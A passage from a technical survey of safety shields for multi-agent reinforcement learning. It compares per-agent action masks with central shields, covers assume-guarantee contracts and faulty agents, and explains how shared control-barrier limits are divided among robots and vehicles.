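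Suppose two robots are in the same row of an open grid with one free cell between them. Each can stay or move in one of four directions, which makes 25 joint actions. Only one is unsafe, the one in which both robots move into the free cell. The method then works as follows:

1. It picks any safe joint action, such as both robots staying where they are. Each mask now contains only "stay".
2. It considers the left robot's four moves. All are safe while the right robot stays, so it adds them all to the left robot's mask.
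3. It considers the right robot's moves. Up, down and right are safe with everything the left robot may now do, so it adds them. It rejects moving left, because the left robot might move right at the same time.

The masks allow 5 × 4 = 20 of the 24 safe joint actions. The left robot can enter the free cell at any time, so the right robot must keep out. The method can avoid always favouring the same agent by considering the agents in a random order in each situation.

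The method also rejects a safe action if a teammate that did not see it could lose track of the shield's state. It never rejected an action for this reason in the grid experiments, because each observation matched only one shield state.

Adalat and colleagues note that the resulting masks are generally stricter than the central shield. On the grid maps, the central shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions on average, and the masks allowed 22.07, or 5% fewer. In a second task, where the agents had momentum, the average was 21.67 with the central shield and 20.81 with the masks, or 4% lower.

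The loss behind these averages is spread unevenly. Removing one action from one agent's mask removes five joint actions. The grid masks exclude an average of 2.93 joint actions, so in at least 41% of situations they exclude none. The loss is concentrated in the other situations, when the agents are close together. The average also counts every situation equally, however often a team encounters it. On a map with a narrow passage, the agents might meet in a contested spot on almost every trip.

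### How comparable the returns were

Melcer and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same four maps and concluded that masks and a central shield gave "comparable" performance. The agents learned independently and had to either swap positions or reach their goals from random starting positions. Each result below is the average of ten training runs. The number after ± is the standard error, which indicates how far the average might be off by chance.

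| Map and start | Central shield | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| ISR, fixed | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 |
| MIT, fixed | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 |
| Pentagon, fixed | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 |
| SUNY, fixed | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| ISR, random | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 |
| MIT, random | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 |
| Pentagon, random | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 |
| SUNY, random | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 |

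"Comparable" reasonably describes the ISR and MIT results, but it is too generous for Pentagon and SUNY with random starts, where the teams with masks scored 8 and 5 points lower, both more than twice the standard error. With fixed starts on SUNY, the team with masks scored higher, by a similar amount relative to the standard error. Averaged over all eight rows, the teams with masks scored about 2.5 points, or 3%, lower.

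Judging by the standard errors, the loss on Pentagon looks more like learner failure than a limit on what the masks allow. If the masks simply made agents wait for each other, every run should have lost a similar amount, and the results should have varied about as little as with the central shield. But the standard error with random starts was seven times as large, so some runs must have done much worse than others. With fixed starts, nine runs scoring about 88 and one scoring about 30 would produce the reported 82.0 ± 5.8.

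In 2024, Melcer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 runs for each setting. They discounted rewards by 10% for every step of delay, so all the scores are lower. With random starts, the SUNY gap disappeared, with the masks scoring 11.9 and the central shield 10.6. The Pentagon gap remained, with the masks scoring 32.4 ± 1.9 and the central shield 39.6 ± 2.8. At that discount rate, one or two extra steps could explain the gap. Masks from two newer methods scored 37.2 and 34.1 on the same map, so part of the gap may depend on which masks the team got.

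### When the stricter rules scored higher

In the task with momentum, one agent had to move past the other without colliding or drifting too far away. In 2022, masks and a central shield gave identical results on this task when the agents could see each other's relative position and velocity. The masks did better when the agents could see only positions, scoring 82.8 ± 2.3 to the shield's 70.9 ± 5.8 with fixed starts, and 80.5 ± 1.4 to 70.8 ± 1.7 with random starts.

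The masks cannot have raised the best possible return, so this advantage must come from learning. Melcer and colleagues later suggested that a mask based on an agent's own observations could make the task easier to learn because it is consistent. Under a central shield, an agent may try the same action twice in what looks like the same situation and find it allowed once and replaced the next time because its teammate chose differently. An agent learning on its own cannot predict this.

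The explanation is plausible, but the advantage did not reappear when they repeated the task in 2024. With random starts, the masks scored 26.0 ± 3.2 and the central shield 29.7 ± 3.8. With fixed starts, both scored about 33.

A different task from 2024 provides better evidence. Two agents on a ten-by-ten grid could see only adjacent cells unless they turned on a flashlight, which then needed two steps to recharge. With random starts, agents whose masks took account of one previous observation scored 57.2 ± 2.4, while those under a central shield scored 16.9 ± 14.3. With fixed starts, where learning was more reliable, the central shield scored higher, at 55.3 against 45.7. Whether separating the checks appeared to improve or reduce the team's performance therefore depended on whether the starts were random or fixed.

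### How far the agents can see

The randomly acting agents in Yang and Yoshida's experiments follow shields that have memory. The designer writes a short program describing which states the team may enter next. A compiler turns this program into a machine that tracks the states the team could be in and outputs a mask of allowed actions for each agent. The compiler then derives a separate machine for each agent, which lists the possibilities consistent with what that agent has seen. The agent may take an action only if its mask allows that action in every possibility on the list.

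They compared two such programs. The conservative one groups together all the states the team could be in, so a joint action must be safe in every one of them. The permissive one first separates the states according to what the agents can currently see, so each pair of masks has to be safe in fewer states. The results show how often all the agents reached their targets:

| Team and grid | Viewing radius | No shield | Conservative shield | Permissive shield | Permissive shield had no safe action to offer |
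|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, 4×4 | 0 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| Two agents, 4×4 | 1 | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Two agents, 4×4 | 2 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Three agents, 3×3 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 29.2% | 36.3% |
| Three agents, 4×4 | 1 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Three agents, 4×4 | 2 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |

Letting agents see two cells away instead of one barely helps when there are two agents, but with three it doubles the success rate and almost eliminates the cases where the shield has no safe action available. The larger grid has nine obstacles, so three agents share only seven free cells and often get in each other's way.

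The two shields differ far more than most of the masks and central shields did in the earlier experiments. With two agents and a viewing radius of 2, success is 5% under the conservative shield and 93% under the other, although both consist of per-agent rules, use the same observations and prevent all collisions. The conservative shield often forces agents to stay where they are, and training does little to help. In a separate test on a three-by-three grid, agents trained under it did only slightly better than agents choosing at random.

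The baseline in these experiments is a team with no shield, which usually fails because its agents collide. Two shielded agents with a viewing radius of 2 failed to reach their targets in 7% of runs, but Yang and Yoshida did not test a central shield, so this figure does not measure how much capability is lost by checking each agent separately. Agents that move at random might often run out of time under a joint check as well.

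Melcer and colleagues included a central shield when they limited their agents' sight. In one set of tests, agents could see each other only within two cells. This is enough to avoid collisions, since agents further apart cannot reach the same cell in one step. Both of their new methods could therefore build safe masks without memory.

The scores still varied widely. On Pentagon with fixed starts, masks from one method scored −2.4 ± 8.5, masks from the other scored 48.5 ± 7.4, and the central shield scored 35.2 ± 8.6. The researchers saw no reason other than chance for one method to produce better masks. But the weaker method often failed when they randomised its choices, and they then used a single fixed set of masks. If that set gave the wrong agent the right of way, it could have affected many of the runs.

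### What memory can restore

The flashlight task shows a much clearer loss from limited observation. On a six-by-six grid, agents had to move at every step, and turning on the flashlight let them see up to five cells away for one step. The table gives average scores with random starts, for masks that use the current observation alone or also remember one or two earlier ones:

| Steps to recharge | Masks, no memory | Masks, one step of memory | Masks, two steps of memory | Central shield |
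|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 |

An agent that remembers where its teammate was can rule out some places the teammate might be now, so it can keep moving safely for a short time after the light goes out. When the flashlight takes six steps to recharge, two steps of memory reduce the gap from about 101 points to 14. The agents still choose independently and exchange no messages.

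Some of the remaining gap probably exists because the central shield has access to both agents' positions even when the agents cannot see each other.

Memory makes the masks harder to compute. Without memory, the solver found them in less than a tenth of a second. With one step of memory it took three seconds, and with two it took four and a half minutes, as the number of variables in the problem grew from about 15,000 to 26 million.

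### Masks learned from experience

All these methods need a model of the environment. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead let agents learn their masks by trial and error. A neural network gives each of an agent's actions a safety score between 0 and 1, and the mask contains every action that scores above 0.5. The network scales the scores so that the highest is always 1, and the mask is therefore never empty.

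A collision does not show which agent should have acted differently, so during training the system also calculates a score for the joint action. This joint score is either the lowest of the agents' individual scores or a separate score for the combination as a whole, whichever is higher. After a collision, training pushes the joint score towards zero. This can only happen if at least one agent's score also falls, so training determines which agent gives way.

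The separate score covers safe joint actions that the masks exclude. In the example where only (1,1) is unsafe, the masks {0,1} and {0} exclude the safe joint action (0,1). The system can score (0,1) highly as a combination without adding action 1 to the second agent's mask.

They tested this in a cramped simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare soup. The agents had to make mistakes first, but by the end of training they took no unsafe actions. The team earned almost as much reward as one with no shield, and the researchers suggest that the masks may have been slightly too cautious. They did not compare it with a team under a central shield, so the small difference could come from the safety requirement itself.

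On a grid map, agents with the learned masks earned more reward than agents with no shield. Each step slightly reduced the agents' reward and a collision ended the episode, so unshielded agents first learned to crash into each other as quickly as possible. The masks soon prevented this, so the agents using them had to look for the goal.

### What small grids can measure

Collision avoidance is an easy test of independent choice because agents interfere only when they are close together, and one can usually wait while the other passes. In the 2022 experiments, an agent lost 1 point for waiting one step and earned 100 for reaching the goal. The loss would be much larger if the opportunity disappeared while the agent waited, as in the earlier example where a team of ten lost 90% of its reward under fixed permissions. Researchers have also built tasks in which no useful independent masks exist.

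The grids in these experiments are small enough to solve exactly. The largest of the four maps has 230 cells, so two agents can occupy it in 52,670 ways. With 25 joint actions for each, a program would have to consider about 1.3 million combinations to find the best possible return under a central shield. It could do the same for any given set of masks, and the difference between the two returns would be the optimality gap, with no learning involved. None of these papers reports that calculation, so it is still unknown whether the Pentagon masks ruled out the best routes or only made them harder to learn.

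## Simulated teams whose permissions rely on each other's promises

When Melcer and colleagues' method gives one robot the right of way, that robot's mask is safe only if the other robot obeys its own mask. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such dependence explicit. The designer specifies a promise about each agent's behaviour and proves that the agent can keep it as long as the others keep theirs. Computer scientists developed the approach to verify programs and circuits with many parts, which often have too many combined states to check directly.

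Two agents can sometimes rely on each other's promises without making the proof circular, and Abadi and Lamport (1995) explain when in *Conjoining Specifications*. Suppose two programs each control one number, both numbers start at 0, and each program repeatedly copies the other's number. Each promises that its own number will always be 0, provided the other's is. Both numbers stay at 0, because the first program to change its number would have to break its promise while the other's number was still 0.

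Now suppose each program promises that its number will eventually be 1 if the other's will. Each can keep this promise, because it would copy the 1 from the other program, but when they run together, both numbers stay at 0 forever. Mutual promises work for "always 0" because a program can only break it at a particular moment, whereas there is no moment at which a program breaks "eventually 1". Properties that can only fail at a particular moment are called safety properties, and mutual promises are sound for these. For example, two robots can rely on each other never to enter a reserved cell, but if each promises to move eventually, provided the other does, both may wait forever.

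### A fixed order of promises

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) used promises to build shields for a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random, and a learning agent drives each of the other nine. Once a second, each agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, knowing only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Cars that collide stop, and their agents lose control of them.

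The natural rule is for each car to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but no local shield can guarantee this for a car with another car behind it. The car behind might hit and disable it, leaving it unable to avoid the car ahead, which can reverse in this model. Seeing the car behind would not help, because the agent still could not stop that car from hitting it.

Brorholt and colleagues solved this by putting the promises in a fixed order. The rearmost car has nothing behind it, so it can promise not to hit the car ahead without assuming anything. The next car relies on that promise to make its own, and so on up the line. No promise depends on a later one, so the proof is not circular. The designer has to supply the promises. The researchers describe this as "an art", although here the promises follow directly from the safety requirement.

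Local shields took far less computation than a central one. With only three cars, the central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the researchers reduced the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the local ones. For the full 200 metres, they computed one local shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine agents.

The experiment cannot show how much return the cars lose in exchange for this saving, because it had no ten-car central shield as a comparison. Brorholt and colleagues did train one learner that chose the actions of all nine cars together, but it also had to obey the local shields, so its results reflect how hard it is to learn nine cars' actions at once, not what a joint check would allow.

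Each team's score was the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, so a lower score meant the cars followed more closely. Random driving under the local shields scored 71,871, and the joint learner did only slightly better. Agents trained one after another, from the front of the line to the back, scored 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. This order works because the shields prevent the cars behind from affecting those ahead. It does not guarantee the lowest total score, because each agent minimises only its own gap.

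A team trained without shields reached 16,854, or about 19 metres, in its best run, but its cars risked crashing. The ten-metre difference therefore combines the performance lost to safety with any loss from separate checks and from the learning method.

Simple arithmetic suggests that separate checks could matter here. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the car ahead may brake at any moment until it is reversing at 10 metres per second, the model's limit. If the car behind coasts for one second before reacting, it matches each change of speed a second late, and the gap shrinks by 30 metres. A local shield must therefore require more than 30 metres before it lets the car coast. A joint check could let both cars coast much closer together, because it would also verify that the car ahead was not about to brake. Only the car directly behind the randomly driven one would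 still need the full distance.

Their second example was a chemical plant in which ten production units pass material to one another and to two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must never run dry. One of these two units cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier may deliver less than its consumer takes. Brorholt and colleagues therefore made every unit promise not to run dry, starting with the three that depend only on outside suppliers. The local shields took less than a second to compute, but computing a central shield was again infeasible.

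Units trained in sequence had a cost of 172, compared with 292 for the joint learner under the same shields. In this example, the promises may rule out valuable behaviour. The original requirement allows the other eight units to run dry, which could be worthwhile when outside supplies are expensive.

### Promises certified together

Adalat and colleagues removed the need for a fixed order and automated much of the search for promises. They write promises in a restricted temporal logic that can express "always", "in the next state" and "unless". For example, an agent can promise to stay on a plate unless the team has reached its goal. The language excludes promises that something will eventually happen, which are the ones that can fail when agents rely on each other. A contract contains one promise per agent, and the method certifies it as follows:

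1. It checks that the promises together imply the team's safety specification.
2. It turns each promise into a monitor, a small program that tracks whether the agent has broken it, and combines the monitors with the states of the environment.
3. It starts with all of these combined states and removes those in which an agent has broken its promise. It also removes any state in which every non-empty product set of actions could take the team outside the remaining states.
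4. It repeats this until a round removes nothing. The states left form the greatest fixed point, the largest set in which the team can stay by using masks.
5. If the team's starting state is among them, the contract is certified. For each remaining state, the method picks one safe product set and gives each agent its part as a mask.

In the two-agent example, agent 2 promises to always pick 0, so the method rejects any product set that lets agent 2 pick 1 and accepts the masks {0,1} for agent 1 and {0} for agent 2.

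A contract changes only which safe product set the team uses. The team still needs the joint computation, because the combined states cover all of its agents. Brorholt and colleagues' shields took seconds to compute because each covers only what one agent observes. Adalat and colleagues report that choosing among contracts added little to training time, but their timings exclude building the library of contracts beforehand.

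Certifying promises together may add less than it seems to. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) shows how to turn circular proofs into ordered ones and vice versa. Every true property has an ordered proof, although the proof may need intermediate claims that describe everything the earlier parts do. This result applies to systems whose parts are already fixed. For a team, it means that once a designer has safe masks, an ordered proof of their safety exists, so the benefit of certifying promises together is in finding the masks.

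Other researchers have tried to derive the promises. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) computes a template for each robot that describes what every correct controller for it must do. The template becomes the robot's part of the contract, and the robot can use any strategy that fits the template.

### What the theorems guarantee

Adalat and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that a team with a certified contract always satisfies its safety specification if every agent stays within its mask. The team starts in one of the states that survived certification, and every joint action the masks allow keeps it within that set of states. Every promise is intact in all of these states, and the promises together imply the specification.

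The second theorem concerns return. Let *π** be the best safe policy for the team, *J*(*π*) the expected return of a policy *π*, and Π(*C*) the policies that a contract *C* allows. If at least one contract in the certified library *L* allows *π**, then

max over *C* in *L* of max over *π* in Π(*C*) of *J*(*π*) = *J*(*π**).

The best contract in the library then has no optimality gap. Certified contracts allow only safe policies, so none can do better than *π**, and one contract allows *π**.

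The difficulty is the assumption about the library. Adalat and colleagues show that it holds if the promises can distinguish the best actions from the others and the search includes a contract whose masks contain only the best actions. This is the many-step version of fixing the best joint action in advance. The theorem therefore shows that suitable contracts can exist, but not that a search limited to short promises will include one.

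Each agent must also be able to work out its current mask from the active contract's number and its own observations. Otherwise, the team must communicate at every step, even if certification succeeds.

The third theorem says that the team can switch between certified contracts without becoming unsafe, provided it switches only between episodes. This lets a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, select the contract during training. The team trains under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes and records its average return. After trying every contract once, the bandit picks the contract *C* with the highest score,

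*μ*(*C*) + *β*√(log(1 + *N*)/*N*(*C*)),

where *μ*(*C*) is the contract's average return, *N*(*C*) is the number of blocks the team has spent on it, and *N* is the total for all contracts. Older blocks count for 5% less after each new one, because returns change as the agents learn. A larger *β* gives rarely used contracts a greater bonus. There is no proof that the bandit settles on the best contract.

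All agents need to know which contract is active, so its number acts as a shared signal. Identifying one contract in a library of 390 would take nine bits. But the signal can only change between episodes, so agents cannot use it to respond to an opportunity that arises partway through one.

### Six benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six tasks, each with two or three learning agents. They compared 15 algorithm variants: five learners without safety measures, three that treated violations as costs, five with shields but no contracts, and two with contracts. The table shows how many contracts the search considered and certified. An "ordinary shield" is made of unilateral masks.

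| Task | Safety specification | Ordinary shield possible? | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps between cars stay within limits | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland | No train becomes deadlocked | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent fails when it tries to load food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| RWARE | Unloaded robots make way for robots carrying requested shelves | No | 1,369 | 16 |
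| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always go back through the doors | No | 2 | 1 |

Pressure Plate shows most clearly what a promise can add. Two agents, the holders, each keep a door open only while standing on a plate. A third, the runner, has to pass through the doors to reach a goal. Until the team reaches the goal, the runner must always be able to get back through any door it has entered or passed.

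The runner cannot keep a door open itself, so a rule that protects it whatever the holders do must keep it out of the doorways, and it never reaches the goal. In the certified contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate before the team reaches the goal, and the runner promises to satisfy the original specification. The runner's mask can then let it through an open door. The search considered only two contracts and certified one, so the bandit had only one to choose. This result shows that a suitable promise helps, but not whether a search can find one among many.

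In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, an unloaded robot must not remain directly in front of a robot carrying a requested shelf. Whether the unloaded robot gets out of the way can depend on both robots' moves, so it may have no action that is safe regardless of what the other robot does. None of the contracts kept for this task required more than the safety specification itself, because the robots only needed to rely on each other to satisfy it.

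In Connector, agents lay paths across a grid, and one cell is reserved for the first agent. The first agent cannot stop the second from entering that cell, so it has no action that is safe regardless of what the second does, and its unilateral mask is empty. The second agent can easily stay off the cell by itself, so the problem comes from holding the first agent responsible for something that only the second controls.

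Each certified contract proves that safe independent masks exist, because certification requires a safe product set in every remaining state. The three "No" entries therefore do not rule such masks out. Melcer and colleagues' method of growing masks from a safe joint action might also have worked in these tasks, but it was not among the 15 variants. The experiments show that contracts can do better than unilateral masks, but not whether they do better than other well-chosen masks.

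Even where an ordinary shield exists, it may allow the agents to do little. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents must load an item of food together, and an agent that tries alone fails. Unilateral masks must forbid loading, because the partner might not join in, so the team cannot earn the reward for collecting the food. Contract masks can allow loading, but only at steps where both agents must load, because if either were free to do something else, the other might load alone and fail.

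In this task, Adalat and colleagues' preference for larger masks would usually favour forbidding both agents to load, a choice that a useful contract has to rule out. They note that the library contained safe but low-reward contracts, and they set *β* to zero so that the bandit would not keep choosing those.

In the three tasks where ordinary shields were possible, teams with contracts got more reward than teams with those shields. Their reward moved towards that of a single learner that controlled every agent under a shield. Adalat and colleagues report these results only as learning curves, so they do not give a numerical gap. Any remaining difference between the teams with contracts and the single learner could come from the masks or from the difficulty of several agents learning separately.

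Each result comes from three training runs of a million steps, too few to measure small differences reliably. The instances were also small. The car task had two controlled cars with a top speed of 2, whereas Brorholt and colleagues' version had nine with a top speed of 20, and Connector used a five-by-five grid. Several layouts deliberately put agents in conflict, such as two trains meeting on a single track, so the results do not show how often ordinary teams would need contracts.

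### When an agent breaks its promise

Unlike unilateral masks, the contract in the two-agent example does not protect the team if agent 2 malfunctions. Suppose agent 1 always picks 1 to earn the 10, and agent 2 malfunctions once in 1,000 decisions and also picks 1. The contract earns about 9 more per decision than the unilateral masks, but each malfunction causes an accident. Its average return is higher as long as the penalty for an accident is less than about 9,000. This comparison does not apply if the safety specification is strict, because then no amount of reward can justify an accident.

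The designer can reduce the risk by having the more reliable agent make the promise. This helps less when many agents must keep promises. If each of nine cars has a 0.1% chance of failing on a trip, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.9%.

One broken promise can also release other agents from theirs. In Abadi and Lamport's form of assume-guarantee reasoning, an agent's guarantee may fail only after its assumption has failed. An inspector can therefore trace a chain of failures to the agent that broke its promise first. But the proof does not guarantee safety after that first failure. If a car is hit from behind, its guarantee to keep a safe distance from the car ahead may no longer hold.

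Adalat and colleagues define their masks only for the states that survived certification. If a faulty agent takes the team outside those states, the remaining agents have no masks, and the designer would have to add a separate emergency rule. The researchers did not examine this problem in their experiments, and they turned off the simulator's random malfunctions for the train task.

An emergency rule can help only if a broken promise takes time to cause harm. In Pressure Plate, the door closes as soon as the agent holding it open leaves, and the runner may already be on the wrong side. The team has then violated the specification before the runner can react. A car that detects erratic driving ahead, however, may still have time to brake if it has kept some extra distance.

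*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes ways to make a system tolerate violations of its assumptions. The simplest is to remove the assumption and redesign the system, but this rarely works, because engineers usually add an assumption only when they need it. Another is *k*-resilience, which means that the system keeps its guarantees through up to *k* violations of its safety assumptions, provided that a long enough period without violations follows for it to recover. A designer can also add recovery behaviour to a finished system, but this gives no such guarantee, because the system did not prepare for violations while its assumptions held.

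Teams can apply a similar idea to the number of faulty agents. Masks tolerate one faulty agent if every joint action in which at most one agent leaves its mask is safe. Suppose up to five of ten robots can safely use a loading area at once. If every robot keeps its promise, five can have permission to enter. If one might enter without permission, only four can have it. In general, if *k* robots fit and *f* might be faulty, *k* − *f* can have permission, and the team gives up a share *f*/*k* of the capacity. On a single-track railway *k* is 1, so no train could have permission to enter if the masks had to tolerate even one faulty train.

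Training can also prepare agents for faulty teammates. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) introduced a system that makes agents malfunction during training at the moments when a malfunction matters most. The system improved final performance by up to 44.6% in Level-Based Foraging. Such training can recover reward, but it does not restore the safety guarantee lost when a contract is broken.

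An uncooperative agent may gain from promises that only its teammates keep. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) studied groups in which only some agents had shields. In one game, each of five agents decides whether to put a coin into a common fund, which grows by some factor before all five share it equally. If the factor is 2.5 and a shield forces one agent to contribute while the others keep their coins, the contributor ends up with 0.5 coins and each of the others with 1.5. If all five contribute, each gets 2.5.

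As Chatterji and Acar gave shields to more of the five agents, contributions rose. Total reward also rose in the range where contributing helps the group but leaves the individual worse off. Unshielded agents cooperated more when they shared neural-network parameters with shielded ones during training. A designer can share parameters within a team trained together, but not with an agent that someone else has built. The shields also encourage cooperation in general rather than preventing accidents. Most of them only make unwanted actions less likely, so they do not guarantee safety at every step.

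Contracts can also allow for some failure. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines each part's probability of keeping its promise into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system succeeds. For example, if ten agents each keep their promises 99% of the time, all ten do so at least 90% of the time, even if their failures are correlated. A 90% guarantee may be enough for a delivery task, but it is weak protection against collisions.

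In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) attach promises to subtasks rather than to particular agents, so one agent can replace another. Each contract specifies a time limit and a required probability of success. In their main example, a king, a knight and a rook press plates to open gates in a maze. The king reached its first plate in only 1% of tests, and the algorithm switched the team to a different route and later gave some of that route's subtasks to the knight.

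These replacements took place during training. The method also assumes that agents without a current subtask do not interfere with the others. Replacing an agent can therefore make up for work it fails to do, but cannot protect the team from an agent that interferes.

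## Robots and vehicles that divide a shared safety limit

An agent on a grid chooses from a short list of actions, so its mask can list the ones it may take. Robots and vehicles choose speeds, accelerations and steering angles from continuous ranges, and their safety rules are usually numerical limits. For an inspector to check each robot separately, the team has to divide every shared limit among its members.

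### From a safety margin to a speed limit

Engineers often derive these limits from a control barrier function, a number *h* that depends on the team's state and is never negative while the team is safe. The number may fall, but only at a rate proportional to its current value:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. As *h* gets closer to zero, it has to fall more slowly, so it never becomes negative. If the robots request controls that would break this condition, a safety filter replaces them with the closest controls that satisfy it.

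Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor at speeds *u*₁ and *u*₂ before turning off into side rooms, and they must stay at least 5 metres apart. Let *h* be the distance between them minus 5. It falls at a rate of *u*₁ + *u*₂, so with *γ* = 1 per second the condition becomes *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ *h*. When the robots are 9 metres apart, the limit is

*u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 4.

If robot 1 wants to drive at 3 metres per second and robot 2 at 1, the joint limit allows it. An equal split gives each robot a limit of 2, so robot 1 has to slow down while robot 2 leaves half of its allowance unused. A 3/1 split lets both drive as they wanted, but it works badly if their wishes are reversed:

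| Rule | Robot 1's limit | Robot 2's limit | Speeds if they want 3 and 1 | Speeds if they want 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint limit | None of its own | None of its own | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3/1 split | 3 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Robot 1 has priority | 4 | 0 | 3 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Robot 1 has priority and announces its speed | 4 | Whatever robot 1 leaves | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
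| Unilateral limits | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The last row assumes that each robot has a top speed of 4, so neither can safely move forward if the other might be driving at that speed. The equal split keeps half of the permitted combinations of forward speeds, as is usual when two agents divide a budget, but it slows the team down in both cases.

### Who gives way

In reciprocal collision avoidance, which dates from the late 2000s, each of two robots makes half of the change in velocity needed to prevent a collision. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) explains that decentralised barrier certificates instead divide the limit in proportion to each robot's maximum acceleration. In the corridor, the same rule would give a robot with three times its partner's maximum acceleration a limit of 3. This helps if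 the robot that can accelerate harder is also the one that needs to travel faster.

Xu and colleagues point out that two halves of a condition may not add up to the whole when robots update their controls at intervals. For example, two cars might be side by side, 10 metres apart, and both move forward one metre. If each treats the other as stationary, it calculates that the squared distance between them will rise from 100 to 101 and counts this as a contribution to safety, but the distance does not change.

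Limited brakes can also make the condition impossible to satisfy. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped truck 20 metres ahead, and *h* is the distance between them. With *γ* = 1, the condition allows this speed only if the car immediately starts braking at 20 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, no available control satisfies the condition.

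Xu and colleagues avoid such dead ends by predicting what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route. They use the smallest clearance along the way as the margin. If the vehicles start in a state where they can still avoid a collision, each always has a safe control available. Every vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per time step, then computes its own controls. The guarantee assumes that all vehicles cooperate and that messages arrive reliably and without delay.

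A designer can also divide time instead of speed. *A Decentralized Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Malikopoulos, Cassandras and Zhang, 2016) puts automated cars approaching an intersection into a queue. If a car's path crosses that of the car before it in the queue, it may enter only when that car has left the intersection. If the two share a lane, the second car only has to keep a safe gap. Once a car has its entry time, it can plan its own acceleration to save energy.

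The order of the queue can greatly affect delay. Suppose two cars arrive on each of two crossing roads. Each car takes 3 seconds to clear the intersection before one from the other road can enter, while cars in the same lane can safely enter 1 second apart. The last car enters 9 seconds after the first if the roads alternate, but only 5 seconds after it if both cars from one road go first. Malikopoulos and colleagues allow any order, so a separate optimisation could choose a good one. They also warn that letting crossing cars in only one at a time is too conservative when the intersection is large.

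### Limits that adjust while the robots move

No fixed split suits both pairs of wishes in the corridor. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm*, describe a way for agents to adjust the split themselves while always respecting the joint limit. Each agent *i* keeps an auxiliary variable *y*ᵢ, a number that has no physical meaning of its own. In the corridor, the robots obey

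*u*₁ + (*y*₁ − *y*₂) ≤ 2 and *u*₂ + (*y*₂ − *y*₁) ≤ 2.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the *y* terms and leaves *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 4. The robots therefore respect the joint limit for any *y*₁ and *y*₂, as long as each robot obeys its own inequality. If both values are zero, each robot has a limit of 2. If *y*₁ is −0.5 and *y*₂ is 0.5, robot 1 has a limit of 3 and robot 2 has a limit of 1.

The agents repeat four steps:

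1. Each agent sends its *y* to its neighbours.
2. It finds the best action that satisfies its own inequality. It also computes a multiplier *c*, which measures how much it would gain from a slightly looser limit.
3. It sends *c* to its neighbours.
4. It changes its *y* at a rate of −*k*₀ times the sum of the differences between its own *c* and each neighbour's, where *k*₀ is a positive constant.

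Allowance therefore shifts to the agents that need it most. In the corridor, the multiplier is how much a robot must reduce its desired speed. If the desired speeds are 3 and 1 and the robots start with an equal split, robot 1's multiplier is 1 and robot 2's is 0. With *k*₀ = 1, their limits are 2.63 and 1.37 after half a second and 2.86 and 1.14 after a second. The limits approach 3 and 1 and always add up to 4. If the desired speeds are 4 and 2, the limits again approach 3 and 1. Each robot then moves one metre per second slower than desired, which is what a central filter would choose.

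Tan and colleagues prove that this works for any number of linear constraints on a connected network. For any joint action that satisfies the constraints, some values of *y* let every agent take its part. Dividing the unused part of the joint limit equally among the agents gives these values. The adjustable limits therefore allow every joint action that a central filter would. If the constraints and the agents' goals stay fixed, the agents' actions converge to the central filter's choice. If they change slowly, a modified update rule with a large enough *k*₀ lets the actions catch up with that choice in finite time.

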